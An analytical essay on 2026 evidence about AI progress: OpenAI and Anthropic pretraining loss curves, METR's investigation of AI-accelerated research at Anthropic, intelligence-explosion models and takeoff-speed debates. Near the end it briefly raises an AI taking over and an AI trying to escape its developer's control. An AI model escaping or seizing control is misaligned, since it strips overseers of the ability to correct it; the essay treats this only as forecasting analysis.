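*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, using the example sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in a long text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. A loss of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−0.99</sup>, or 37 percent, for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47 percent.

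Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text and that the techniques developers apply afterwards mostly harness it. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's base models, which have been through pretraining only, going back to GPT-3.5. The loss was measured on code from OpenAI's own software that the company had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives more exact values for several models, along with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

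| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but the index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which leaves the loss unchanged. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3.

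Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to this record for METR, leaving out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR considers any speed-up from four to ten times plausible.

The first of those slopes averages over an uneven history. The loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, then stayed nearly level for most of three years. The pace of 2026 is therefore extraordinary compared with the plateau, but much less so compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The record doesn't support concluding from the two slopes that OpenAI had never improved its pretraining this fast.

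A fast fall in loss still needs explaining. In the usual formulas, part of the loss is permanent and each further drop of the same size takes more compute than the last, so the curve should flatten if compute grows steadily. The compute needed for the recent drop depends on the size of the permanent part, which nobody has published for this text. Gundlach and colleagues measured a slope close to 0.09 for transformers. If the rest of the loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power of 0.09, going from GPT-4o's 0.904 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would take about 7 times as much compute if the permanent part were zero, and about 130 times as much if it were 0.5.

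Predicting a model's abilities from its loss is even harder. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Released models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra if loss kept falling at the rate seen since February, or almost three years after it at the earlier rate. But Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI is extrapolating from a single earlier case, in which mathematical ability began to improve rapidly at around 0.76.

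### Could the measurement be misleading?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out text. Ord also objected to the use of code in the test, because developers have been training their models on more and more of it. A newer model could therefore do better on the test without being much better at predicting other text.

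Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* checked the second objection on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web pages, on code and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because the models came from other companies and none of them was tested on a private codebase.

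OpenAI tests every model on the same private codebase, but if the company assembled it recently, its AI systems may have written part of it. A new model would easily predict such code if its training data came from similar systems. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how old the code is and who or what wrote it.

Mowshowitz mentions that a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may also distort the graph. GPT-4o and later models use a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, so each token covers slightly more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the graph makes GPT-4o look worse than it was and hides some of the progress made after GPT-4. Because the change came in 2024, it could have made the earlier slope too flat, and so exaggerated the ratio of seven, but it can't have produced the fall in 2026.

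### Anthropic's curve

A second company's record provides a better check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the loss of Claude models since 2023. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it in reply to Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a basis for limits on AI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports from Kaplan's post that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because the companies measure loss on different data and in different units. The values below come from 机器之心.

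| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
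| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The loss fell by an average of 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview, then about twice as fast, at a rate of 0.043 a year, between Mythos Preview and the unreleased model of November. This is a milder change than the sharp downward turn in 2026 that 机器之心 describes. Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by early December, had a loss of 0.237, about the same as the unreleased model of August.

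Part of that doubling may come from how models are dated. An unreleased model enters the record while the company is still using it privately, whereas most earlier models enter it on their public release. Mixing the two kinds of date makes recent progress look faster. Anthropic's curve therefore supports the claim that pretraining has sped up, but at most twofold, and shows no sevenfold change like OpenAI's.

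### Compute, a backlog or new methods

Anthropic's lower losses do not seem to come from larger training runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and in many cases far less. Kaplan said that better algorithms had become the main source of new abilities. METR's investigators, who saw Anthropic's private figures on training compute, were also confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speedup.

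OpenAI has not published the compute behind its curve, and Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same graph with training compute in place of dates. GPT-4.5 does provide a clue. It was much larger than its predecessors, yet its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's. Loss then fell four times as much between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Unless the later training runs were enormous, OpenAI must also have changed its methods or its data.

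A backlog of unused improvements could have had the same effect. In 2025 most of the field's attention went to reinforcement learning, as Raschka recalls, while research on pretraining continued more quietly. If OpenAI spent two years collecting better methods, better text and new data centres before using them in a new series of base models, the loss would stay flat and then drop steeply, even if researchers had worked at a constant pace. In that case, the average slope over the whole period would be a better guide to future progress than the slope since February.

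This explanation predicts that the fall will slow as the backlog runs out. So far it hasn't slowed. OpenAI's unreleased model is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic's three unreleased models improved from one to the next. But nine months of data from OpenAI is too little to rule out a backlog that takes a year to use up. The next few base models will be a much better test than the present data.

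New ideas about pretraining could also be responsible, and neither company has said which methods it changed. Raschka expects that some of the gains come from "fairly boring work", such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. That would fit Patel and Han's finding that better data has contributed more than better model designs since 2019. One large idea or many small ones could produce the same loss curve, so the curve can't show whether OpenAI made a conceptual breakthrough. Pachocki's forecast suggests that he doesn't expect the major discoveries in 2026. According to overfeed.news, he wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements", like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

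The timing is evidence against AI research assistance as the original cause. A developer has to finish pretraining a model before releasing it, so the work behind the models of February 2026 took place in 2025 or very early in 2026. According to Anthropic's figures, Claude was leading less than 1 percent of the company's research and development in February and more than 26 percent by August. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most were each running about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and more than $7,000 worth by the end of August. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects these numbers to show how fast AI assistance is growing, but they also show that it was still fairly small when OpenAI's loss began to fall. Programmers were already using AI to write code in 2025, so it may have helped somewhat, but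 it is a much better explanation for the acceleration in the autumn of 2026 than in the spring.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on AI assistance comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

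METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before rests largely on AECI. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was only 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

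Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speedup may not extend to messier work. METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason.

If AI accounts for about 80 percent of a doubling in speed, as METR guessed, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The timing of OpenAI's loss curve is consistent with this, since the change there also seems to have begun before AI was doing much of the research.

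Evidence about individual researchers points in the same direction. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in one of the organisation's *Notes* (2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is smaller than eightfold because coding is only part of the job. Someone who spends half the day coding and does that half eight times as fast finishes the same work in 56 percent of the time, which makes them 1.8 times as productive. They might gain more by shifting their effort towards tasks that AI speeds up. A company usually gains less than its individual researchers do, because they still have to share its chips for their experiments.

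Outsiders can't verify the most important steps in METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removals were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say that the removals mattered. It also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. The 80 percent figure is an informed opinion from people who saw more than anyone else outside the company.

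Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

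The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

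### One break at each company

Soon after METR published its report, the blogger Nostalgebraist offered a different reading of the Anthropic data in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He compared each developer's best scores on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and stayed at that pace afterwards. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when its pace doubled.

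If AI assistance had doubled the speed of research on top of the doubling from reasoning models, the leading models should now be improving at four times the original rate. Nostalgebraist sees only one doubling at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic about a year later. He asked why Anthropic's couldn't simply come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted after OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

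This is a serious alternative, but the loss records that appeared a few weeks later count partly against it. Pretraining loss has fallen faster at both companies, and reinforcement learning can't lower it. At OpenAI the faster fall came more than a year after the first reasoning model, so it must have a separate cause. But METR found that OpenAI's progress on the capabilities index had sped up much less than its progress on loss, which is what we would expect from Nostalgebraist's account, at least for the index.

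Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress happens outside pretraining. Among his 19 models, a formula based on loss and release date predicted the index score well. With the same loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. About 52 percent of the progress would therefore have happened without any improvement in pretraining loss. Ivanov isn't sure that the same share applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. It could be higher for short periods, since the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the AECI score by 10.5 points without changing the loss.

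Model size may explain another part of Anthropic's acceleration. The company's largest models belonged to its Opus series until 2026, when the larger Mythos series took over. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph to allow for the change of series. A sudden jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier speed, fitted the scores quite well. This is consistent with METR's argument against a jump with no change in speed, since the speed also increases here. With so few models, the data can't distinguish a doubling in speed from a jump and a smaller increase. A jump and a smaller increase would leave less of the acceleration for AI assistance to explain.

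### Can AI find the ideas?

AI systems can speed up research without having major ideas of their own. They can write the code for an experiment, watch it run and try the next variation. Dwarkesh Patel thinks this kind of work is most of what AI research needs. Earlier in 2026, he would have guessed that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

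Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Within about three years, language models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to winning olympiad gold and then to producing hundreds of research results. In October, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. Patel had once asked why models with so much knowledge from so many fields never combined it into discoveries, and in mathematics they had begun to do so.

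Ord, whom Patel quotes, thinks people conclude too much from these successes. Besides proving given statements, mathematicians decide which questions are worth asking and invent fields, such as topology, that change how others think. Ord sees very little evidence that current AI can do either.

Patel accepts this but thinks AI research is different. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants a method that trains a better model, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. Deep learning has advanced for 15 years without much new theory. Patel therefore thinks a machine that tries an enormous number of combinations of ideas from neighbouring fields would be more valuable in AI than in mathematics.

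Before the transformer appeared in 2017, many researchers already knew that attention, the mechanism that relates distant words to one another, could help a network handle long passages and train on many chips in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have combined these ideas into the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, the field had not searched thoroughly enough, and AI could do a more thorough search.

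Hindsight weakens the example, because Douglas already knew which combination to look for. In 2015 there were many other ways to combine known parts, and most would have led nowhere. But the example still matters, because many people had the parts and overlooked the result for a long time, whereas several physicists thought of the chain reaction within a week of the discovery of fission. If AI research contains many combinations that took people years to notice, AI systems that search continuously could find some of them quickly.

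Such a search needs a reliable way to tell when it has found something. Cindy Wu argues that most of the work in building AGI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can pursue without cheating. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist, such as loss on unseen text, how quickly a system masters a video game it has never played, or how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He adds that a real improvement tends to help in many areas. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same training helped in other fields.

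OpenAI's loss record shows both the strength and the weakness of this reply. Measures can confirm a breakthrough like the reasoning model, but they are less help in deciding where to look for one. A search aimed only at lower pretraining loss would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 was the more capable model. It would have missed the reasoning model altogether, because the idea concerned a stage of training that pretraining loss doesn't measure. A search that also used mathematics problems would have detected the gain, but someone still had to think of training a language model that way and give it enough compute to show a result.

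Testing ideas is also more expensive in AI research than in mathematics, because the value of some training methods becomes clear only in large runs. If a method saves 10 percent in a small test and 75 percent in a large one, a system that runs thousands of small tests may discard it along with dozens of others that save about 10 percent. Kaplan says that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. In an earlier trial by Prime Intellect, AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in the NanoGPT contest and gained only 2 percent. That contest is a poor place to look for large ideas, and newer systems may do better, but the result suggests that running more experiments does not necessarily lead to more discoveries.

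Patel has a better case on data. In his study with Han, most of the improvement in public training text came from better filtering and synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without being experts in the subjects the text covers, so an AI trained to do machine-learning research could probably take it over. That would speed up progress without a conceptual breakthrough.

### When research feeds itself

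If AI improves the research that produces better AI, AI could keep improving without additional chips. Economists and forecasters call the extreme version of this a software intelligence explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses METR's conclusion that it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's conclusion covers only what it could observe over eleven weeks. Whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

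Models of the process usually express this with a single number:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

Suppose AI does all the research, and its software becomes twice as efficient. The same chips can then do twice as much research, which raises efficiency by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>. If r is above 1, each round of improvement goes faster than the one before. For example, when r is 1.2, the factor is about 2.3, which is more than the doubling that started the round. If r is below 1, the process gradually slows down. When r is 0.8, the factor is only about 1.7.

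Some innovations save more compute in larger training runs, which makes r harder to measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves a factor of only 1.1 at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP but 4 at 10<sup>25</sup>. Historically, developers discovered such methods and then built much larger runs, which made the methods more valuable. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay roughly constant, so a new method would bring only the gain available at the existing scale. Estimates of r that include the benefit of later growth in compute are therefore too high for that scenario.

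Davidson agrees with the objection but thinks the error is small, because of how companies probably measure their progress. In his example, which also uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026. The older methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3. To remove the effect of growth in compute, it should test the 2026 methods with the compute of 2025. The older methods might then need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to match the result, which makes the gain 2.5.

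The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements. The company also compares the new methods with last year's rather than with the networks of 2012, so the transformer's growing advantage isn't counted as new progress every year, as it would be in Byrnes's imaginary history. Davidson's invented correction is also about the right size for an idea that depends strongly on scale. It reduces the gain from 3.3 to 2.5, a factor of 1.3, and by Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, tripling the compute raises the transformer's advantage over an LSTM by a factor of 1.4.

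Even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1, the threshold for an explosion. Growth rates are proportional to the logarithm of the gain, so correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate by about a quarter. An estimated r of 2 would fall to about 1.5, which still implies an explosion, but an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, which doesn't. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would show which case applies. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published loss curves, but without the compute used for each model or any test of new methods at an older scale.

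Kaplan's remarks on compute partly support Davidson's side. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer that put no limit on its own research could stay at the front of the field without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single training run. If so, new methods can remain useful without ever-larger runs. But experiments would still use a lot of compute, and a shortage could slow the search for ideas even if it didn't reduce the value of the ideas found.

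### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project discussed these questions on Patel's podcast. As Patel (2026) summarises in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

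Erdil said that his disagreement with Kokotajlo comes mostly from one belief. Kokotajlo expects better AI to use a fixed stock of chips, and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, so much more efficiently that ten years of progress could fit into about six months. Erdil thinks the available evidence can't justify much confidence that this feedback loop would continue through so many orders of magnitude before fading. METR's finding of a doubling doesn't settle the disagreement, because both men can accept that AI has made research twice as fast and still disagree about whether the next doubling will be easier or harder.

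Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will do the entire research process in 2027. He expects the known weaknesses of current systems, such as the huge amount of data they need to learn, would then disappear fairly quickly. In effect, he predicts that AI will supply whatever ideas are still missing. Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of work is 2040, which allows much more time for obstacles that faster research doesn't remove.

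Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on much more than Patel had expected, and neither considered the gap between their probabilities very large. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move Erdil from 20 percent (odds of one to four) to 50 percent (even odds), the lower edge of Kokotajlo's range. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

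## How large and how sudden would the effects be?

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about whether ten years of progress could fit into six months. A single breakthrough can also be measured by how far ahead of schedule it puts the field, and one that puts it two years ahead upsets fewer plans than one that puts it decades ahead. The transformer and the reasoning model each put AI roughly one to four years ahead. Other technologies have occasionally jumped ahead by more than a century. Whether a future idea in AI could do the same depends largely on how useful its early, imperfect versions would be.

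### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its previous trend. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the technology is 95 years ahead. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years moderate and one of more than a hundred years large.

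AI efficiency grows by multiplication, so the calculation uses logarithms:

years = ln(gain) / ln(yearly growth factor)

If efficiency grows threefold a year, a tenfold gain is worth 2.30/1.10, or about two years. A thousandfold gain is worth 6.91/1.10, or about six. The answer depends heavily on the trend that the forecaster starts from:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
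|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption in 2020) | 8.8 years | 26 years |
| 3-fold (the rate measured since) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's best guess for all stages of training) | 1 year | 3 years |

The reasoning model's estimated tenfold gain therefore equalled one or two years of progress. At threefold annual growth, the transformer's gain equalled nearly two years by Ho and colleagues' estimate, and about four by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 77-fold at 2017 budgets. A moderate jump, equal to ten years of progress, would take a gain of about 59,000-fold (3<sup>10</sup>). A large jump, equal to 100 years, would take a gain of about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, which is too large to be of much use as a threshold.

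Measuring a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate shows how surprising it is, which can be very different from how large its effects are. Conventional explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight over a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons then multiplied the best figure by about 2,250, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the old exponential rate. In a field that improves threefold a year, the same increase would take only seven years. But a safety test or a limit on compute would still have to work across a 2,250-fold change.

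### Ten jumps of more than a century

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of sudden technological progress by offering a bounty, asking on social media, and searching for images of abrupt graphs. The group then looked for usable historical data. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports the results for 37 or 38 trends (she gives both numbers). Ten events clearly broke with an established pattern and put a trend more than a hundred years ahead of where past progress would have put it. Another five did so by ten to a hundred years. A further 48 looked like jumps, but the earlier trend was too unclear to be confident.

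Two of the ten came from new physics. They were the nuclear weapon and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at above 90 kelvin (−183 °C). Physicists had understood a 1957 theory to rule this out above about 30 kelvin, until researchers discovered a related material that did it near that limit in 1986, a year before the ceramic.

Several other jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because they couldn't fly the 1,600 miles. The first to cross without stopping, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles caused another jump in 1957. A missile that coasts across an ocean has to travel extremely fast, so the first one with enough range was certain to break the speed record. Grace thinks someone watching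 rocket speeds could have predicted this. Two transatlantic telegraph cables, laid in 1858 and 1866, also suddenly replaced ships for short messages.

The remaining four were things built to be unusually large or powerful: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge in New York, and the Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War. An enormous jump on one measure can have little practical effect. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words and failed after about a month. A very important invention may also produce no visible jump. Penicillin caused none in any of the syphilis measures that the group checked.

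Of the trends that AI Impacts studied, 32 percent contained at least one large jump. On average, a trend had a 0.1 percent chance of a large jump each year, or about 1 percent per decade. These rates are almost certainly too high for technology in general, since people had suggested the cases because they looked sudden. Grace treats the 32 percent as an upper bound at best, and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* says that the project did not try to estimate how often an arbitrary trend jumps. The survey does show that large jumps happen and have several causes.

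The survey also found that jumps tend to come with lasting changes in the growth rate. The rate changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but Epoch AI later found the same pattern in the scores of reasoning models. A planner who sees a jump therefore has less reason to assume that the old trend will resume from a higher level.

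Narrow measures jumped more often than broad ones. Features of particular products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including doubtful ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. If AI is similar, scores on a single benchmark will be a poor guide to how suddenly general ability improves. The only two AI trends in the survey, both from before large language models, were fairly smooth. AlexNet was just a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition systems, and progress in computer chess was so regular that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

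### Does progress come in lumps?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls progress "lumpy" when it arrives in a few large pieces. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he explained that lumpiness determines how much warning people will get. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it depends on a single insight that could come at any time, it has a 0.5 percent chance of arriving next year, which Hanson considered high enough to justify preparing. If it instead depends on 100 separate advances, with an average wait of two years for each, the random delays mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is 2 × √100, or 20 years, and the chance that all 100 arrive within the next few years is practically zero.

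Yudkowsky expects AI progress to come in large jumps, and his main evidence is human evolution. Chimpanzees and people have similar brains and differ in few genes, yet people can do nuclear physics, an ability evolution never selected for. He concludes that a small change in design can sometimes produce a huge range of abilities, and that AI researchers might stumble on such a change. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself. It used none of the human knowledge built into its predecessors and soon surpassed them.

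Hanson replied that one impressive program should barely change anyone's view of the overall pattern, just as one large earthquake barely changes estimates of how often earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. To him, AlphaGo looked no more exceptional than other advances from the previous 70 years of computing. Studies of innovation find that most improvement comes from many small steps. The best locomotives, for example, improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. A big idea also needs many smaller ones before it works well, which spreads its effects over time. Hanson therefore argued in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that one small system is unlikely to suddenly get far ahead of the rest of the world.

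Hanson also pointed out that citations aren't very lumpy. The most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is nearly the same in every academic field. This is weak evidence about progress, because such a uniform pattern may reflect how academics cite one another more than how their fields advance. Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary "in some more fundamental sense".

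Compute-equivalent gains are a more direct measure, and they look lumpier. The transformer supplied most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and they describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. But the gain was also spread out, consistent with Hanson's point, because the transformer's advantage grew only as training runs grew. A single large idea therefore produced years of fairly steady improvement.

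Hanson also said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks badly wrong. That doesn't refute his view of innovation, because someone could have agreed with him about how lumpy innovation is and still thought that far less work remained.

### Christiano and the weaker version

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI would change the world gradually. Before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, he reasoned, someone will build a slightly worse one. He expected that earlier system to be extremely useful already, because developers are trying to make AI useful and will sell whatever they have. He concluded that incredibly powerful AI would appear in a world that earlier AI had already transformed.

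Christiano expected world economic output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, several times any rate the world economy has sustained, so it would be hard to miss. In response to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution did not select them for their ability to build or invent things, so their uselessness at these tasks doesn't show that a nearly human mind designed for them would be useless too.

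Yudkowsky accepts that a weaker version will exist but doubts it will matter much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started in 1942, its builders had a reactor that almost worked, but it produced no useful power. An AI that contains 19 of the 20 ideas it needs may likewise have much less than 95 percent of the effect. Even a useful system may hardly change economic statistics, because laws and habits slow its adoption. He could therefore imagine economic growth staying near normal until an AI took over.

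Neither side was certain. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The history of flight fits both arguments. Aeroplanes flew for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic without stopping, and they were useful for other things in the meantime, as Christiano would predict. But they had no effect on anything that required a non-stop crossing until one succeeded. Much therefore depends on whether AI's most dangerous abilities have a similar threshold. An AI that can almost automate research still saves its developer a lot of work, whereas one that can almost escape its developer's control may be caught if it tries.

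### The evidence from reasoning models and from 2026

The development of reasoning models mostly supports Christiano's view. OpenAI built o1 from a model it was already selling, and o1's successor, o3, was better still. Customers used the early versions, and rivals adopted the method. The new idea changed the speed of progress, but anyone could watch it happen over many months. The figures from 2026 also fit Hanson's expectation that no single developer would get far ahead. On Anthropic's capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost the same as a model Anthropic had in August.

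Mathematics provides better evidence for Yudkowsky. OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by only about a fifth since GPT-3.5 when its models began to produce research results in large numbers. The change in ability was abrupt, and nobody had predicted where it would happen. Weaker systems did come first, reaching gold level at the olympiad a year earlier. But both advances surprised most forecasters, so the earlier systems gave less practical warning than Christiano's argument might suggest.

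Christiano's economic prediction is still open, because world output has not yet doubled within four years or within one. If AI goes on to automate its own development while economic growth stays close to normal, events will look more like Yudkowsky's account. Even then, the two could disagree about the cause, because Christiano's argument concerns useful systems that people adopt, and companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology.

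All this evidence also comes from one paradigm. Language models, reasoning models and the systems of 2026 share most of their methods, so each generation could use the previous one's data centres, software and customers. A new kind of AI might not develop so gradually.

### Byrnes and the brain-like paradigm

Steven Byrnes, who credits the transformer with a huge algorithmic gain, expects the next paradigm to arrive very suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI that learns and solves problems much better than people in essentially every field. He thinks researchers will reach it by discovering a learning algorithm like the human brain's.

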